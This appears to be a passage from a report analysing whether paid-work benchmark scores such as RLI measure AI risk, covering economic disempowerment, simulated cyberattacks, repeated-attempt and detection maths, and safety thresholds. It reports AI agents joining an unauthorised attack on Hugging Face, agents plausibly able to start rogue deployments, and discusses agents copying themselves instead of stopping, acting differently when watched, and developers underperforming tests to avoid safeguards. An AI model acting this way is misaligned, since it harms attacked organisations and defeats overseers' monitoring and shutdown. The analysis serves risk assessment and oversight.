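Paid-work scores are more relevant here than they are to escape, since the argument begins with AI doing people's jobs. Clark reads RLI's rise in roughly this way. He expects organisations with few or no employees to take over parts of the economy, and he is betting that AI gains economically useful abilities faster than people find new ways to stay ahead of it. RLI measures only AI's side of that race, because its 240 projects are fixed and can't include whatever new work people move into.

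*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from jobs and leaves them unable to afford to live. RLI measures the first step, capability. The freelance market shows that demand for human work can fall while agents still fail most jobs, or remain steady because clients don't trust agents.

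Labour's share of national income would be more direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60% in the US for over a century. A steady fall would be worrying even if agents still failed most RLI projects. The economic part of the argument would look much weaker if the share stayed about the same for years after agents could do nearly all of those projects.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the economic part of the argument even if wages disappear. People would still own the companies and the computers, so the income from AI's work would go to people, although very unequally. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers didn't intend) or on a few people gaining most of the power.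 They include a guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either.

This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it hardly applies to people who own no shares. Ownership is also less secure than it sounds. Today, a worker who loses their savings can work to rebuild them, but if human labour were worth nothing, they would depend entirely on the state to protect their property or pay them a benefit.

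The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario include feedback that makes the situation worse but none that slows it down. He thinks a realistic scenario has to allow for organised resistance and serious social conflict.

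His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer, for example, that people might try to protect their economic position through politics while companies used their growing wealth to influence the same politicians. This example explains how resistance could fail but doesn't establish that it would.

Jedlička also thinks that expecting advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. Benchmark scores could contribute to this. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in skills that AI seems about to replace. If students gave up animation after reading that an agent had completed 41% of RLI's projects, there would be fewer human animators, whether or not the agent could animate reliably. Nobody seems to have measured whether scores have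 this effect.

### Does a low automation rate mean low risk?

Fable 5, the best agent in July 2026, failed 84% of RLI's freelance projects, but this is weak evidence that agents can't yet do much harm by themselves, because the projects are a poor sample of harmful work. A rogue agent would probably rely on programming and network skills, where models are strong. RLI excludes back-end development and has no network administration projects, so an agent could fail every animation project in it and still be a skilled hacker.

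An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent does best. If an agent passed all 12 projects of one kind and failed the other 228, its automation rate would be 5%. That is a sensible summary for someone choosing a general-purpose freelancer, but someone worried about misuse of that one skill needs to know that the agent never failed at it.

Harmful work doesn't have to satisfy a client. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some AI code for poor style, but an intruder's code only has to work. Some harmful tasks have a demanding standard of their own, though, because the agent may have to avoid attracting attention.

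The cyber tests show how much the two kinds of ability can differ. The table compares RLI scores with results from The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation from the AI Security Institute, which estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from a later update by the institute.

| Model | RLI automation rate | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
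|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | – | – | 6 of 10 |

The contrast is clearest for GPT-5.5, which failed nearly 94% of the freelance projects but completed the whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one covers 240 different projects and the other covers repeated attempts at a single exercise. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Even at 11%, a model with a single-digit automation rate could sometimes finish a simulated attack that would take a person several working days.

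The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack the industrial equipment beyond them.

These simulations are easier than attacking a well-run company because the networks are small, the agents start with access, and nobody is defending them. The institute also told Mythos Preview to attack, so the results show what the models can do to a weak target under instruction, but not whether an agent would attack anyone without being told to.

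In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The best RLI score published that month was 15.8%. The agents came from more than one model and were working on security tasks, so nobody can match the attack to a single RLI score. Still, anyone who judged the risk by the high failure rate in freelance work would have badly underestimated the harm agents could cause without human direction.

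### A hundred attempts

RLI counts one finished submission per project, but someone with a harmful aim may be able to try many times. If each attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A success rate too low for a freelancer to make a living could still be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even after 23 attempts and 95% after 100 (1 − 0.97^100).

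Real attempts aren't independent, however. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash mostly kept failing the same tasks when it tried them again.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 60% chance of success against 5% of possible targets and no chance against the rest, which still averages 3%. If it picks one target at random and attacks it 100 times, it has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead attacks 100 randomly chosen targets once each, that chance is 95% again. The agent's tendency to keep failing against the same targets therefore lowers the risk to a particular company much more than it lowers the risk that some company is successfully attacked.

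Detection lowers the odds too. Suppose that someone notices each failed attempt with probability d, and that the first failure anyone notices puts an end to the whole effort. If q is the chance that an attempt fails unnoticed, then

q = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

chance of at least one success = p × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

With p at 3% and up to 100 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that someone notices a failed attempt | Chance of at least one success |
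|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

If people notice just one in ten of the agent's failures, and stop the agent when they do, the danger falls by about three-quarters. Monitoring can therefore help a lot even if it misses most attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't learn from its attempts. If it improved after each failure, its chance of success would be higher than the table shows.

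The AI Security Institute's simulations don't help to estimate d, because the agents in them faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Results from the updated simulations would be better evidence of an agent's chances against a well-defended company than a further rise in RLI's automation rate.

### Does a high automation rate mean high risk?

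METR's *Frontier Risk Report* sorts its evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let it succeed). Paid-work scores give direct evidence only about means, and only for some kinds of work.

Distinguishing means, motive and opportunity is useful because an agent can have one without the others. METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. At the time, the best published RLI score was about 4%.

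METR reached this conclusion partly from information supplied by the companies, which could redact details or leave the exercise without public notice. METR also says it held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. If these conditions distorted the report, they probably made it too mild.

A future agent that completed 95% of the RLI projects would be very good at carrying out a brief, which would give it more means to evade control. But its score wouldn't show whether it would stop when its operator told it to or first copy itself somewhere else, because nobody orders an agent to stop during an RLI project. Evaluators also compare finished files and don't review what the agent did along the way. An agent that spent two of its 24 hours on something nobody had ordered would still pass if it delivered good animations.

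Researchers could learn more from the same projects by reading the full record of each run. They could also cancel some projects halfway through and see whether the agent stopped. If it refused to stop, that would be strong evidence of a problem, but stopping would be weaker evidence that there was none, since an agent might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere.

A high score could also change how people treat an agent. At the company with the "2x mandate", people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI use grew. If people give better agents more access and check less of their work, a rise in ability will also give the agents more opportunity.

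Greater ability could also reduce accidents, though. The agents on the Bun port had no harmful aim, but they risked destroying each other's unfinished work by using the wrong commands. An agent that plans well and catches its own mistakes should do this less often. A rising automation rate could therefore come with fewer accidents and more serious deliberate harm, and we can't tell from the score which effect is larger.

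### Paid-work scores in safety decisions

OpenAI, which has used SWE-Lancer in its own safety assessments, rated GPT-4.5 low on autonomy even though the model had earned more than a third of the available money. High notional earnings were therefore not enough by themselves to raise the rating.

A company could go further and promise stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain RLI score. With a threshold of 50%, no published score would have triggered them by November 2026, months after the cyber results and the Hugging Face attack. A threshold of 5% would have covered GPT-5.5, with 15 projects, but not Opus 4.6, with 10, even though a difference of five projects could easily be luck.

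The developer might also control the result by choosing the test conditions. A model that scores above the threshold with 24 hours and a critic agent might fall below it with one hour and poor software. A company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards would then have a reason not to get the best performance out of its model.

A sudden rise in the score could still be a useful warning. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, so the newer model or its set-up must have improved substantially. That would be a good reason to repeat the tests of replication, cyberattack and monitoring on the new model instead of assuming that last year's results still hold.

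### What each risk question needs

| Risk question | What paid-work scores contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent finish long work without help? | Direct evidence, but mostly for design, media and office work | Long tests in software and server maintenance, with a record of all human help |
| Could it pay for its own computing? | Notional income from completed projects | Real income after all costs, and tests of whether it can win clients and get paid |
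| Could it copy itself and keep running? | Very little | *RepliBench*-style tests with current models |
| Could it carry out a serious cyberattack? | Very little, and a low score is no reassurance | Simulations with active defenders, and investigations of real incidents |
| Would it pursue aims that nobody gave it? | Almost nothing, since a failed project usually has a simpler explanation | Full records of what agents do, including when they think nobody is watching |
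| Could people notice and stop it? | Nothing | Tests of monitoring and shutdown against agents that try to evade them |
| Could people gradually lose influence? | Early evidence of which work AI could take over | Labour's share of income, who owns the capital, and who makes the decisions |
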